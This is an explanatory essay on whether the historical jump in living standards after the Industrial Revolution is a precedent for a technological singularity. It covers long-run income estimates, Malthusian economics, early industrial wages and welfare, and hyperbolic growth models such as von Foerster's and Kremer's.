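# Do past jumps in living standards justify expecting a technological singularity to be a real break in human history?

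## What does the argument from human history say?

The technological singularity is a proposed future point at which self-improving machine intelligence makes change so fast that earlier trends no longer help predict what comes next. Many people find the idea far-fetched at first, and long-run economic statistics give them reasonable grounds for doubt. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.9 percent a year since 1870. Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, point out that this trend held through two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification and the arrival of the computer. They see little evidence so far for giving much weight to the extreme scenarios about AI.

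Some writers answer this by going further back. Our species is about 300,000 years old, farming began about 12,000 years ago, and living standards started their sustained rise only 200 or 300 years ago, on the timeline that Matthew Yglesias gives in Slow Boring's *Human history in the very long run* (2021). The steady growth that makes a singularity look implausible is therefore itself the product of a break. That break was the Industrial Revolution, the change to machine production and sustained growth that began in Britain and that historians usually date from about 1760. Anyone who had projected the past forward in 1700 would have missed it. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

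1. For almost all of human history, average living standards were roughly stable.
2. Within a tiny fraction of that history, about the last 0.1 percent, they rose rapidly and many times over.
3. So a large break in a very long trend is possible.
4. So nobody can dismiss a forecast of another large break merely on the ground that such a thing has no precedent.

The argument depends almost entirely on its historical claims. If living standards stayed flat and then jumped, a break is possible, because one has already happened. In *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (Mokyr 2017), Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, gives the accepted view that growth before the Industrial Revolution was slow and intermittent, and that bad years normally undid the gains of good ones. Historical data are needed to establish how flat living standards were over this long period.

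The economist Robin Hanson gave a fuller version of the argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* in 2008. He divides the human past into foraging, farming and industrial eras. He estimates that the foraging population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15 years. Each switch between eras took less time than one doubling had taken in the earlier era, and Hanson concludes that another such switch "could lie ahead". Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* also counts three basic modes of production so far (stone, agricultural, industrial) and asks whether there could be a fourth.

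### Where 0.1 percent comes from

The figure comes from dividing 250 to 300 years of rising living standards by the 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens*. Rapid growth accounts for between 0.08 and 0.1 percent of human history, and the stable period accounts for the other 99.9 percent.

Modern growth's share of human history depends on when each is taken to begin. Yglesias notes that the world as a whole shows no real sign of sustained progress before the second half of the twentieth century, and dating growth from then lowers the share to about 0.025 percent. If growth began 250 years ago, its share is little more than 0.01 percent when history is counted from Hanson's foraging ancestors two million years ago, and about 2 percent when it is counted from the start of farming. Mokyr says that a stationary state describes "97 percent or so of recorded history", which leaves 3 percent for modern growth,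 though the share is nearer 5 percent if recorded history means the roughly 5,000 years since writing began.

Counting people instead of years changes the picture much more, because so few people were alive for most of those years. The standard estimate, from Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, is that 117.0 billion people had been born by 2022, 97.6 billion of them by 1750. About 17 percent of all human births have therefore happened since 1750. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) estimates a total of about 66 billion, of whom 18.3 billion, or 28 percent, were born after 1800. Most of the gap between the totals comes from different assumptions about life expectancy at birth. The Bureau assumes only 10 to 12 years for most of history, which requires about 80 births a year per thousand people to keep the population from dying out.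 Random Lives found no documented population with such short lives over a sustained period, and uses about 24 years for farming peoples, which halves the birth rate. The lower total looks better supported, but nobody has demographic data for the deep past, and Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* treats even the 117 billion figure as an approximation whose order of magnitude may be right.

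The era of rapid growth covers a thousandth of human time but includes between a sixth and a third of human lives. By the Random Lives count, foraging took up 95 percent of human time, but foragers were only 5 percent of the people.

The choice matters less to the argument than the rhetoric suggests. The inference that a break is possible requires one long stable stretch followed by one large departure, and it holds whether the departure fills 0.1 percent of the record or 20 percent. The smaller figure does show how thin the evidence for "normal" growth is, since expectations of steady improvement rest on a few human lifetimes in a handful of countries. But it is a share of the record and not a probability, so it can't be used as the chance of a break in a given year or century.

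### What exactly broke

"Living standards" means what an average person can consume and how well they live. Economists usually approximate this with GDP per capita, the value of a country's yearly output divided by its population and adjusted for prices. Gross world product, or GWP, is the yearly output of all economies. If the population doubles and everyone stays as poor as before, GWP doubles but GDP per capita stays the same, which is roughly the usual account of the farming era.

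Brad DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley, objects on this ground to the cliché that nothing happened before 1800. In *The False Calm Before Steam*, he proposes to track technological capability with an index, average income multiplied by the square root of population. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that the world's population grew from 5 million in 8000 BCE to 795 million in 1750. On those figures, DeLong's index would have risen more than twelvefold even if average income had stayed flat. His point seems right, and it narrows the first premise to living standards, which may have been stable for most of history. Human know-how grew over that time, so a version of the argument that assumes technology stood still until steam is false.

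The distinction matters again for forecasting, because the striking claim about the past concerns income per person, while many of the striking forecasts concern total output. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, defines explosive growth in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) as growth of gross world product above 30 percent a year. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a sceptical treatment of the same evidence, also uses "growth rate" to mean the growth rate of total output. An economy that filled up with machines could in principle reach 30 percent growth without making the average person much richer.

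Doubling time, the number of years output takes to double, makes growth rates easier to compare. For slow growth, it is about 70 divided by the percentage rate. Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish* quotes an estimate from *The Economist* that world growth averaged 0.1 percent a year over the 17 centuries before 1700. At that rate, output doubles in about 700 years, the same order of magnitude as Hanson's 900. Davidson puts growth in income per person in the richest countries since 1900 at 2 percent a year, which doubles income every 35 years. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, considers 7 percent growth, at which the economy doubles every decade and people who have children at 30 could expect those children to end up eight times richer than themselves, provided the gains reach them. At 30 percent, output doubles in 2.6 years,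 but the shortcut becomes less accurate and gives 2.3.

A "break" can also mean several things, including a change in the level of income and a lasting change in its growth rate. Suppose income per person starts at 100 and grows by 2 percent a year, reaching about 269 after 50 years. Wynne and Derr report that economists at Goldman Sachs expect AI to add between 0.3 and 3.0 percentage points to yearly productivity growth over a decade, with a median of 1.5. If income growth rises by 1.5 points for ten years and then returns to 2 percent, income stays about 16 percent above its old path and reaches 311 after 50 years. If growth stays at 3.5 percent for good, income reaches 558 over the same period.

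Under continuous acceleration, the growth rate itself keeps rising. If growth starts at 2 percent and rises in proportion to income, it reaches 4 percent when income has doubled and 8 percent when income has doubled again. With continuous compounding, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, and the next 6.25. The total time approaches 50 years as the number of doublings increases, so income goes to infinity in year 50. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth, which keeps a constant percentage rate, never reaches infinity in a finite time.

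The Industrial Revolution greatly increased the growth rate, but researchers disagree about whether it was a single step from one steady rate to another or part of a much older acceleration. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) explains how the answer affects what we should expect next. If history is a sequence of growth modes, long periods each with its own typical rate, the present mode may continue at its modest pace until a new and perhaps much faster one replaces it. If growth has instead been accelerating continuously, we should expect it to keep getting faster by default.

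### What "singularity" means

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected nine meanings of the word in Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Three of them matter most here:

- A singularity can be a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, like the hyperbolic one above, although Sandberg adds that few people, if any, think literally infinite progress plausible.
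- It can be a horizon beyond which prediction fails, because change is too fast or the minds behind it are too far above ours, a sense that Sandberg traces to the writer Vernor Vinge.
- It can be runaway machine intelligence, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s as an "intelligence explosion": a machine better than any human at designing machines designs a better one, and so on.

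Writers often conflate different ideas of the singularity, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained. He sorts singularity thinking into three schools (accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion) and observes that their modest claims support one another while their bold ones conflict. For example, someone who extends today's smooth trends in computing to 2099 is assuming that smarter-than-human minds will neither make the future unpredictable nor speed up the trends.

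Hanson defines a singularity more loosely than any of these, as an overwhelming departure from prior trends, with very fast and uneven change afterwards. The adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution both meet that definition, which is why Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* can say that a change of this size has "happened twice before". Because the precedent follows from Hanson's definition, a reader can accept it without accepting that anything in the past resembled an infinite curve, a prediction horizon or a runaway intelligence.

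### A possible break and a likely one

The four-step argument supports a weak conclusion, that a further break is possible and that lack of precedent is no reason to rule it out. People often pair this with a stronger conclusion, that a break is likely soon. *The Economist*, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), reports that Silicon Valley's enthusiasts expect AI to raise growth to 20 or 30 percent a year before long. It grants that this may sound preposterous but adds that, as the enthusiasts point out, for most of history "so was the idea that the economy would grow at all". This history is a reason not to dismiss such growth as preposterous, but it doesn't support the claim that it will happen soon.

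Davidson keeps to the weak conclusion when he reasons from history alone. His "ignorance story" is that growth has sped up greatly in the past, nobody fully understands why, and so it would be strange to rule out another acceleration. Even when he adds economic models of automation elsewhere in his report, he finds explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), two researchers at the institute Epoch AI, are similarly careful. They compare a possible tenfold acceleration from AI to the Industrial Revolution, consider nine counterarguments, and conclude that these do not decisively rule out the acceleration.

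Holden Karnofsky, who was co-head of Open Philanthropy, uses the weak conclusion to answer an objection to forecasts of transformative AI. The objection is that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, that transformative AI would mean something far faster, and that "the world simply doesn't change that fast". In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky calls this reasonable and says it makes him especially sceptical of very early dates. But he replies that growth has not been steady over the whole of economic history, so a forecast of rapid change needs good evidence but not extraordinary evidence. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, he adds that the reply holds whether the past was one long acceleration or a series of separate growth modes, though he thinks it is somewhat weaker in the second case.

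In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about half by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He did not get those odds from the history of living standards, which he offers only as a reason not to reject them out of hand. Hanson relies much more on history. He calculates that if the next switch between growth modes resembled the last two, the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a week and a month. The calculation depends on growth modes following a pattern, and very few cases support that pattern.

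Precedent is also a matter of degree. Harford notes that China, Japan and South Korea reached growth of 7 percent while they were catching up with richer countries, but that growth this fast has never happened at the technological frontier. Growth of 30 percent for the whole world has never happened. The growth rate has changed a great deal in the past, and someone can accept that while doubting any particular size, date or cause for the next change.

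The argument also does not imply that the next break will be an improvement. Yglesias draws only the weak conclusion, and he applies it to both good and bad outcomes. On the account he follows, farming made the average person worse off for thousands of years, so he no longer dismisses the fear that automation could do the same. He thinks today's children could conceivably build self-improving machines that colonise the galaxy. He also thinks a collapse into 50,000 years of poverty would not necessarily be outside the observed norm, and he does not claim to know which is more likely.

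## Did living standards really stay flat and then jump?

Living standards did broadly stay flat and then jump, but the evidence for the flat stretch is considerably weaker than the evidence for the jump. The jump also took longer and reached most of the world later than the usual chart suggests.

### The income record

Most charts of long-run income are based on the work of Angus Maddison, a British economist who spent decades estimating the output of every part of the world since the year 1. After he died in 2010, colleagues continued his work as the Maddison Project. Its current release, Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2024), covers 169 countries and runs to 2022. The figures are in international dollars, which are adjusted so that a dollar buys roughly the same amount in any country or year.

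The release has regional averages only from 1820 onward, according to the documentation in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*. World averages for earlier dates still have to come from Maddison's own estimates. Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) starts from the 1820 level and applies Maddison's growth rates backwards, and the first three rows of the table below do the same. The figures for 1820 and 1900 come from Bolt and van Zanden's OECD chapter, and the last figure comes from Our World in Data's page on economic growth. Both sources use the project's 2020 release.

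| Year | World income per person (2011 dollars) | Multiple of 1820 | Quality of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 820 | 0.7 | Guess |
| 1000 | about 790 | 0.7 | Guess |
| 1500 | about 1,000 | 0.85 | Guess for most of the world, reconstruction for parts of Europe |
| 1820 | 1,174 | 1 | Reconstruction from indirect evidence |
| 1900 | 2,212 | 1.9 | Reconstruction, fairly good for Western Europe |
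| 2018 | 15,212 | 13 | Official statistics |

The current release, the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), gives a slightly larger rise of 1,271 percent between 1820 and 2020, which made the average person nearly 14 times as rich. Over the eighteen centuries before 1820, average income rose by about 43 percent, or 0.02 percent a year. At that rate, income takes about 3,500 years to double. HumanProgress' *Global Income Is Rising*, which uses older versions of the same estimates, shows almost the same pattern. Average income was 800 dollars in the year 1, did not change for a thousand years, and reached 1,140 dollars by 1800.

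Only the last row of the table is a measurement in the ordinary sense. In *The First Update of the Maddison Project*, Bolt and van Zanden (2013) grade the data by region, and official statistics cover every region only from 1950. For 1820, they have indirect estimates for Western Europe, East Asia and the English-speaking settler countries, and a mix of proxies that they grade as low quality for everywhere else. For earlier dates, they label their weakest class of estimates "guestimates".

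Historians who reconstruct early incomes mostly work from wages and the share of people living in towns, since both tend to rise and fall with output. Tax records allow a more direct calculation in a few places, such as England in 1086, Tuscany in 1427 and Holland in 1514. Maddison's original dataset had 158 observations for the years before 1820, and the current one has close to 2,800. Large disagreements remain. Even for the Roman Empire, about which historians know a fair amount, estimates of income per person range from 600 to 1,000 dollars in 1990 prices. Estimates also depend on which year's prices are used. When Bolt and van Zanden projected incomes backwards from a 2011 comparison of price levels, Iraq came out as the richest country in the world in 1820, probably because oil was expensive in 2011. They kept the 1990 comparison for the historical part of the series.

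Some of the flatness in Maddison's estimates is an assumption. For the year 1000, he entered an income of exactly 400 dollars per person (in 1990 prices) for Britain, Scandinavia, the lands of the former Soviet Union and the whole of the Americas. He took 350 to 400 dollars as the subsistence level, the income below which people cannot survive for long. The identical figures reflect what he believed about poor societies and are hardly evidence of what people in these places produced.

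Subsistence does provide one good argument, though, and it doesn't require data from the year 1000. Maddison's subsistence minimum is roughly 560 to 640 dollars a year in the units of the table. A population can fall below it in a famine but can't stay there for generations. So average income can't have started much below 600 dollars, however far back one goes, and it can hardly have more than doubled by 1820. It has risen nearly fourteenfold since then. The minimum is a rough figure, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the comparison to fail.

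This argument leaves open the opposite possibility, that people in the distant past were better off than their descendants in 1820. In *The Logic of the Malthusian*, the economic historian Gregory Clark doubts Maddison's early figures and argues that the average person in the farming economies of 1800 lived, if anything, worse than our remote ancestors. Some historians of Asia also reject Maddison's numbers, and two of them, Andre Gunder Frank and Robert Denemark, suggested that his incomes for Asia before 1820 might be too low by a factor of two. If the same were true of the whole world, the rise since 1820 would shrink to about sevenfold, but growth before then would be no faster. These objections concern how poor people used to be, and none of them implies that living standards grew steadily over the long past.

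### Six measures of well-being

Income is only part of how well people live. Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, tried to find out whether the same jump appears in other things that matter. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who finished the study in his own time, first listed what he took to be the basic aspects of human well-being. Then he looked for a measure of each with estimates going back to about 1000 BCE. He ended up with six:

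- life expectancy at birth, for physical health
- GDP per capita, for economic well-being
- the share of people living in extreme poverty, also for economic well-being
- energy captured per person per day, as food, fuel and raw materials
- war-making capacity, as a stand-in for technology
- the share of people living in a democracy, for political freedom

Muehlhauser uses war-making capacity as an odd-looking measure of human welfare. He chose it because rulers and soldiers kept unusually good records of it, it means much the same thing in every century, and a society that can fly bombs across the world can also fly people and goods there.

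He drew all six measures on one chart, from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE, each with its own vertical scale. The lines stay nearly level for 2,800 years and then bend sharply shortly after 1800. Life expectancy is typical. He estimates that the world average stayed between perhaps 25 and 30 years before industrialization, and that by 2000 it was about 36 years above its old peak. He also marked the major events of recorded history on the chart and found that none had a comparable effect. By his figures, the Black Death killed close to a tenth of the world's people but caused no lasting change in any of the six lines.

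Muehlhauser places the upturn in the world averages somewhere between 1800 and 1880, decades after the usual starting date of the Industrial Revolution. He assumes for convenience that industry caused the upturn, but says this assumption is quite plausibly wrong and hard to prove.

The chart adds less to the income figures than six separate lines would suggest. For life expectancy and extreme poverty, Muehlhauser had no yearly data before modern times, so he drew a gently sloping line to represent what historians believe. His source for democracy begins in 1800, so he set every earlier year to zero. He is confident that a proper count would look much the same, and he is probably right. The figures for energy and war are the historian Ian Morris's estimates for only the leading societies of the West and the East, and both depend heavily on technology, as income does. The lines agree partly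 because they measure overlapping things.

His income line also shows a bigger jump than the estimates of Maddison's successors, Bolt and van Zanden. It uses estimates that DeLong published in 1998, in which world income per person stays between 90 and 200 dollars (in 1990 prices) until 1800 and reaches 6,539 dollars by 2000, a rise of more than thirtyfold. Bolt and van Zanden estimate that it rose a little over eightfold between 1820 and 2000. Much of the gap arises because DeLong lowers past incomes to account for goods that nobody could buy at any price, such as antibiotics. This adjustment is reasonable, but the size of the jump then depends on how one values new goods, and there is no single right way to do that.

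Anything that grows at a constant percentage rate looks flat and then vertical on an ordinary scale if the period is long enough, so the chart's hockey-stick shape proves little by itself. A logarithmic scale is a fairer test, because constant growth appears on it as a straight line. Muehlhauser's lines still jump after 1800 on a logarithmic scale. The income table also shows faster growth, from 0.02 percent a year before 1820 to about 1.3 percent a year since.

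Muehlhauser's data omit some of what matters most. He found no usable long-run data on happiness or on social life, such as trust and the quality of people's relationships, because researchers began to measure these only recently. He left out adult height, which archaeologists can infer from bones, because he couldn't find a worldwide average he trusted. He would also have preferred to use the share of people not enslaved instead of the share living in democracies, but he gave up trying to estimate it, partly because he lacked data and partly because forms of bondage differ so much between cultures that it is hard to say what to count. From his reading, he suspects that slavery did not track the other measures until about 1900. There is good reason to believe him, since Lancashire's mills, the symbol of the Industrial Revolution, spun cotton that enslaved Americans had picked, and the number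 of people enslaved in the United States kept growing until the Civil War.

### How technology can improve while people stay poor

People invented a great deal before 1800, including the plough, the windmill and the printing press, but these inventions did not make them rich. The standard explanation comes from Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman who published it in 1798, just as it was ceasing to be true of his own country. Economists call an economy Malthusian when better technology leads to more people but hardly any rise in income per person. CORE Econ's *Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits* explains that when technology improves, each farmer produces more and the population grows. Each farmer then has less land, so output per farmer falls and living standards return to where they began.

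A made-up village of 1,000 people has a fixed amount of land and harvests 10,000 sacks of grain a year, or 10 sacks each. At that level, births equal deaths. When people have more, fewer of their children die and they marry earlier, so the population grows. Because the land is fixed, each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. The harvest grows with the square root of the population, so doubling the number of people raises it by only about 41 percent. Then a better variety of seed raises every harvest by a fifth.

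| Stage | People | Harvest (sacks) | Sacks per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new seed | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| First harvest with the new seed | 1,000 | 12,000 | 12 |
| Population growing | 1,200 | 13,145 | 11 |
| Population stable again | 1,440 | 14,400 | 10 |

The villagers who adopted the seed were better off, and so were their children. If each sack above 10 adds a quarter of a percentage point to yearly population growth, half of the gain disappears in about 50 years and three quarters in about a century. By the end, farming is 20 percent more productive and the population and the harvest have both grown by 44 percent, even though the first and last rows of the right-hand column are the same. DeLong's index of technology, which is income multiplied by the square root of population, rises by the full 20 percent, because the square root of 1.44 is 1.2.

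A steady stream of inventions does not free the village either, so long as the stream is slow. If technology improves by 0.05 percent a year, the population grows by 0.1 percent a year. In this village that takes an income of 10.4 sacks, and income stays at 10.4 sacks for as long as the improvements keep coming. So a flat line for income is compatible with progress that never stops. To escape, a society needs technology to improve faster than population can catch up, or it needs families to stop having more surviving children as they grow richer. (A larger population may also produce more inventors, the idea behind the population-based models of growth.)

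The evidence for this account is fairly good. The Black Death, the nearest thing to an experiment, reached England in 1348 and killed almost half of the population, and the survivors abandoned the worst land and farmed the best. On the Maddison Project's figures, English income per person was about 40 percent higher in 1400 than in 1348. According to *The Malthusian Trap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, wages then fell across Europe as the population recovered, reaching their lowest point around 1600. That is right for much of the continent, but Bolt and van Zanden report that wages around the North Sea, in England and the Low Countries, more or less held the level they had reached after the plague, while those in Germany, Italy and Spain fell back towards subsistence. Population growth was therefore already doing less to lower wages in the region where industry later began.

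Comparing countries is a second way to test the theory. If it is right, good soil should have made countries more crowded but not richer. Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor tested this for the year 1500 in a 2011 paper, summarised by Our World in Data, and found that places with more productive land had denser populations but no higher incomes. This fits Clark's summary of the whole period, that technical advance "produced people, not wealth". Ashraf and Galor's result for density is firmer than their result for income, because most incomes for 1500 are guesses.

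In a Malthusian economy, a disease that kills more people makes the survivors richer, so higher income per person doesn't always mean that life has improved. England's high wages in 1400 look like progress on a chart of income per person, but they were a consequence of one of the worst disasters in its history.

### Early farming, and the good and bad centuries

On the simple Malthusian account, farming should have left people about as well off as foraging had. Many scholars think it left them worse off. In *WEEK 2*, a set of notes for his graduate course, DeLong (2026) writes that people who gave up hunting and gathering for wheat, rice and maize became shorter, sicker and more unequal. He also describes life for the great majority between 5000 BCE and 1500 as nasty, brutish and short.

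The village shows how a better technology could have this effect. In the long run, its income per head settles at the level where births balance deaths, whatever the technology. Settled families can have children closer together than foragers, who have reason to space them widely because they are always on the move. Suppose that settling down lowers this level from 10 sacks a head to 9. With the improved seed, the population then grows to about 1,780 and income falls to 9 sacks a head. Total output is much higher than before, but everybody is poorer. Diets built around a single grain, and diseases that spread in crowded settlements, would harm health even where the amount of food stayed the same.

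Nobody has income figures for the transition to farming, so the case that health fell relies on bones from particular sites. Muehlhauser left the farming revolution out of his comparison because the data are so limited, though he calls it perhaps the best rival to the Industrial Revolution. The likely fall in health still matters for the first premise of the historical argument, because "roughly stable" is too simple a description of living standards over the whole of human history. The evidence suggests that before industry, no rise in living standards lasted and the biggest change was probably for the worse.

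Within the farming era incomes also moved about a good deal. Bolt and van Zanden collect estimates for many places (in 1990 prices):

- In Egypt, income was between 700 and 800 dollars in the year 720, and about the same in 1480 and in 1780.
- Japan rose from 400 dollars in 720 to almost 700 in 1850.
- England and Holland each had about 900 dollars in 1300. By 1800 Britain had 2,100 and Holland 2,600.
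- Spain was no richer in 1800 than in 1300, and northern Italy was poorer.
- India declined almost continuously from 1600 to 1870.

Later work found that China's income per person fell by about a third during the eighteenth century. The long-run average is flat, but a fall that large would have mattered to the people who lived through it.

England and Holland do not fit the idea of a flat past well, since their incomes more than doubled before factories had spread. But that took five centuries. At 2 percent a year, England's gain would have taken a little over 40 years. In the Maddison Project's figures, English income per person barely changed between 1400 and 1661, then rose by about half by 1700. The series switches from England to Great Britain in 1700, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. Our World in Data dates England's escape from the Malthusian trap to about 1650, a century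 before steam-powered factories, and Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson date the start of sustained productivity growth there to about 1600. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre calls these exceptions pockets of growth, and finds that the world economy began to accelerate only after 1820.

### Industrial Britain's slow and disputed start

Growth was slow at first even in Britain, where the Industrial Revolution should have been most sudden. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4 percent a year between 1770 and 1830, or at most about 27 percent over the sixty years. On the Maddison Project's figures, income per person grew by 0.27 percent a year from 1700 to 1766 and by 0.26 percent a year from 1766 to 1820, so these averages don't show when the Industrial Revolution began. The new methods of spinning cotton and smelting iron were spectacular, but most people still worked on farms,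 in small workshops or as servants. Growth in income per person then rose to 1.1 percent a year between 1820 and 1870.

Workers gained even less than these figures imply. The economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 percent. His output figure is higher than the one above partly because his period includes the faster 1830s. Profits took most of the difference between output and wage growth. Allen named this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of the Manchester poor in the 1840s. The pause lasted for most of a working life, until wages began to grow faster than output per worker later in the century.

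Optimists dispute the wage figures. In 1983 the economists Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that the real wages of English manual workers nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein replied in 1998 with a new index of prices and earnings, in which the typical worker gained less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Clark then used the wages of building workers and found faster growth than Feinstein had. Most of the disagreement is about the cost of living: which goods to count, how much rents rose, and how to allow for spells without work. It affects the size of the gain after about 1820, but even the optimists' figures show little improvement in the decades before.

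The optimists have a better reply, based on Malthus. In the village above, doubling the population with no new technology cuts income by almost 30 percent. England's population nearly doubled between 1760 and 1820, yet wages held steady, which was a departure from how farming economies had behaved. By this standard, the break began well before ordinary people could feel it, even though the wage series looks flat.

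Wages also leave out how long people worked for them and how long they lived. *Optimism or pessimism?* (Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong, 2021) combines wages, life expectancy, working time and inequality into a single measure of English welfare from 1760 to 1850. It weights them using standard economic theory, in effect by how much income a person would give up for an extra year of life or an extra hour of rest. *Industrialization, health and human welfare* (Gallardo Albarrán, 2022) gives the results in plain terms.

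Between 1760 and 1800, real wages in England fell by almost 0.3 percent a year. Life expectancy rose by five years, which was enough to make up for the lost purchasing power. But working time and inequality were also rising, and once the two researchers counted these, overall welfare fell by about 0.3 percent a year. After 1800, wages rose, health stopped improving, hours and inequality stopped rising, and welfare grew by 0.7 percent a year until 1850. At those rates, welfare did not regain its 1760 level until about 1817.

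Gallardo Albarrán estimates that the working year grew from roughly 2,500 hours at the start of the period to 3,200 at the end, equivalent to going from a 48-hour week to a 62-hour week with no holidays. British output per person rose by about half between 1766 and 1850. If the share of people at work stayed the same, more than half of that rise came from people working longer, and output per hour grew by less than 20 percent.

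This composite measure depends on how heavily it weights lost leisure and greater inequality. Families who chose to work more to buy tea, sugar and cotton clothes may not have felt poorer, while those who worked longer because bread had become expensive surely did. The measure also omits schooling, polluted air and rivers, and factory discipline, but Gallardo Albarrán doubts that including them would change his main conclusion that English workers' lives did not improve drastically until after 1850. His results give the optimists some support, because better health added more to welfare than higher wages did over the whole ninety years. Wages alone therefore understate how much life had improved by 1850, though GDP per capita overstates it.

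### How sudden was the break?

The first decades of the break were gradual on the scale of a single lifetime. British income per person rose by about 23 percent between 1766 and 1830, and much of that went to people who were already well off. A Briton born in 1830 who lived to 1900 saw average income slightly more than double. The abrupt changes came later and elsewhere, as poor countries adopted methods that others had spent generations developing. By Bolt and van Zanden's figures, Chinese income per person rose nearly sixteenfold between 1950 and 2016, a period that some people alive today remember from start to finish.

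Measured century by century, the break is plain, but growth picked up in steps rather than all at once. World income per person rose by about 8 percent between 1700 and 1820, by 91 percent in the hundred years to 1920, and then more than sixfold by 2016. The rise reached most people later than this average suggests. In East Asia, income per person was 1,089 dollars in 1820 and 1,122 dollars in 1950. In South and Southeast Asia, it went from 929 to 1,070 dollars over the same period. These regions held a large part of humanity, and their modern rise in income began within living memory. The upturn just after 1800 happened mainly in Western Europe and the countries that Europeans had settled, where incomes were high enough to pull up the world average.

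On the scale of all human history, these changes seem to happen at once. The delay between Lancashire and Shanghai, Engels' pause, and the doubling of English incomes before steam are all too small to see. There is a precedent for a very large change in living standards on any of these scales. It is much harder to find a precedent for a change that transforms most people's lives within a few years of its beginning, and early industrial Britain is not one.

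## Was the Industrial Revolution the continuation of a long acceleration?

Income per person barely rose before 1700, but total output had been growing for thousands of years because the population had. Some researchers believe that the growth rate of output had also been rising all that time. If they are right, the Industrial Revolution continued an old trend in output rather than breaking from it. Because that trend, if extended, reaches infinite output this century, a singularity would also continue it and would need no precedent. The evidence from before about 1500 is too poor to show whether such a trend existed. Growth certainly accelerated after 1500, but the acceleration ended in the second half of the twentieth century.

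### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* that set doomsday for Friday, 13 November 2026, the day they calculated that the human population would become infinite. Shendruk (2026) explains in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that they had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years and found that growth was speeding up. In 1960 the population was doubling about every 30 years. Under their formula, the doubling time would fall to five years in 2016 and six months by late 2025.

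The formula is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. That gives 1.4 billion people for 1900 and 2.7 billion for 1960, when the real figures were about 1.6 and 3.0 billion. The predicted population doubles each time the number of years left halves, and becomes infinite when no years are left.

The exact date was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that his paper gives a margin of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster also didn't expect the explosion to happen. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, notes that von Foerster's paper envisages a "people-stat" to keep the population within bounds.

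The day has now passed with a little over 8 billion people alive, a number the formula had predicted for about 2004. But Shendruk finds that the formula matched the real population until the 1990s, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994 the population was still ahead of the formula's schedule. With three fitted numbers, the formula described two thousand years of estimates and then forecast another thirty or so, and that success needs an explanation.

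### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) starts from the Malthusian economy. The village example in the previous section didn't explain where the improved seed came from. Kremer's explanation is that people invent such improvements, so a larger population produces more of them. If everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas. Inventing an idea takes the same effort however many people use it, and everybody can use all of the ideas.

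The model has four steps:

1. Output is A × p^a, where A is the level of technology, p is the population, and a is a number below 1 because the amount of land is fixed. Output per person is therefore A / p^(1−a).
2. Population adjusts until output per person is back at the level where births equal deaths. For A / p^(1−a) to stay constant, population has to grow 1/(1−a) times as fast as technology. (In the village a was one half, so population grew twice as fast.)
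3. Each person contributes to technology at the same rate g, so the growth rate of technology is g × p.
4. The growth rate of population is therefore c × p, where c stands for g/(1−a).

So the growth rate of the population is proportional to its size. In symbols, dp/dt = c × p². Dividing both sides by p² shows that the quantity 1/p falls by the same amount, c, every year. If the population starts at p₀, then after t years

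p = 1 / (1/p₀ − c × t).

The bottom of this fraction shrinks steadily and reaches zero after 1/(c × p₀) years, when the population is infinite.

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990. In most versions of his regression, each extra billion people is associated with about half a percentage point more population growth a year. If the figure is exactly half a point, a population of 3 billion in 1960 initially grows at 1.5 percent a year, reaches 6 billion in 1993, 12 billion in 2010 and 24 billion in 2018, and becomes infinite in 2026. This matches von Foerster's year partly by luck, since Kremer's full-sample estimate, 0.52, gives a date about three years earlier.

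He also found a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas divided the inhabited world into regions that had almost no contact until about 1500. If population drives invention, the largest regions should have ended up with the best technology and the densest populations.

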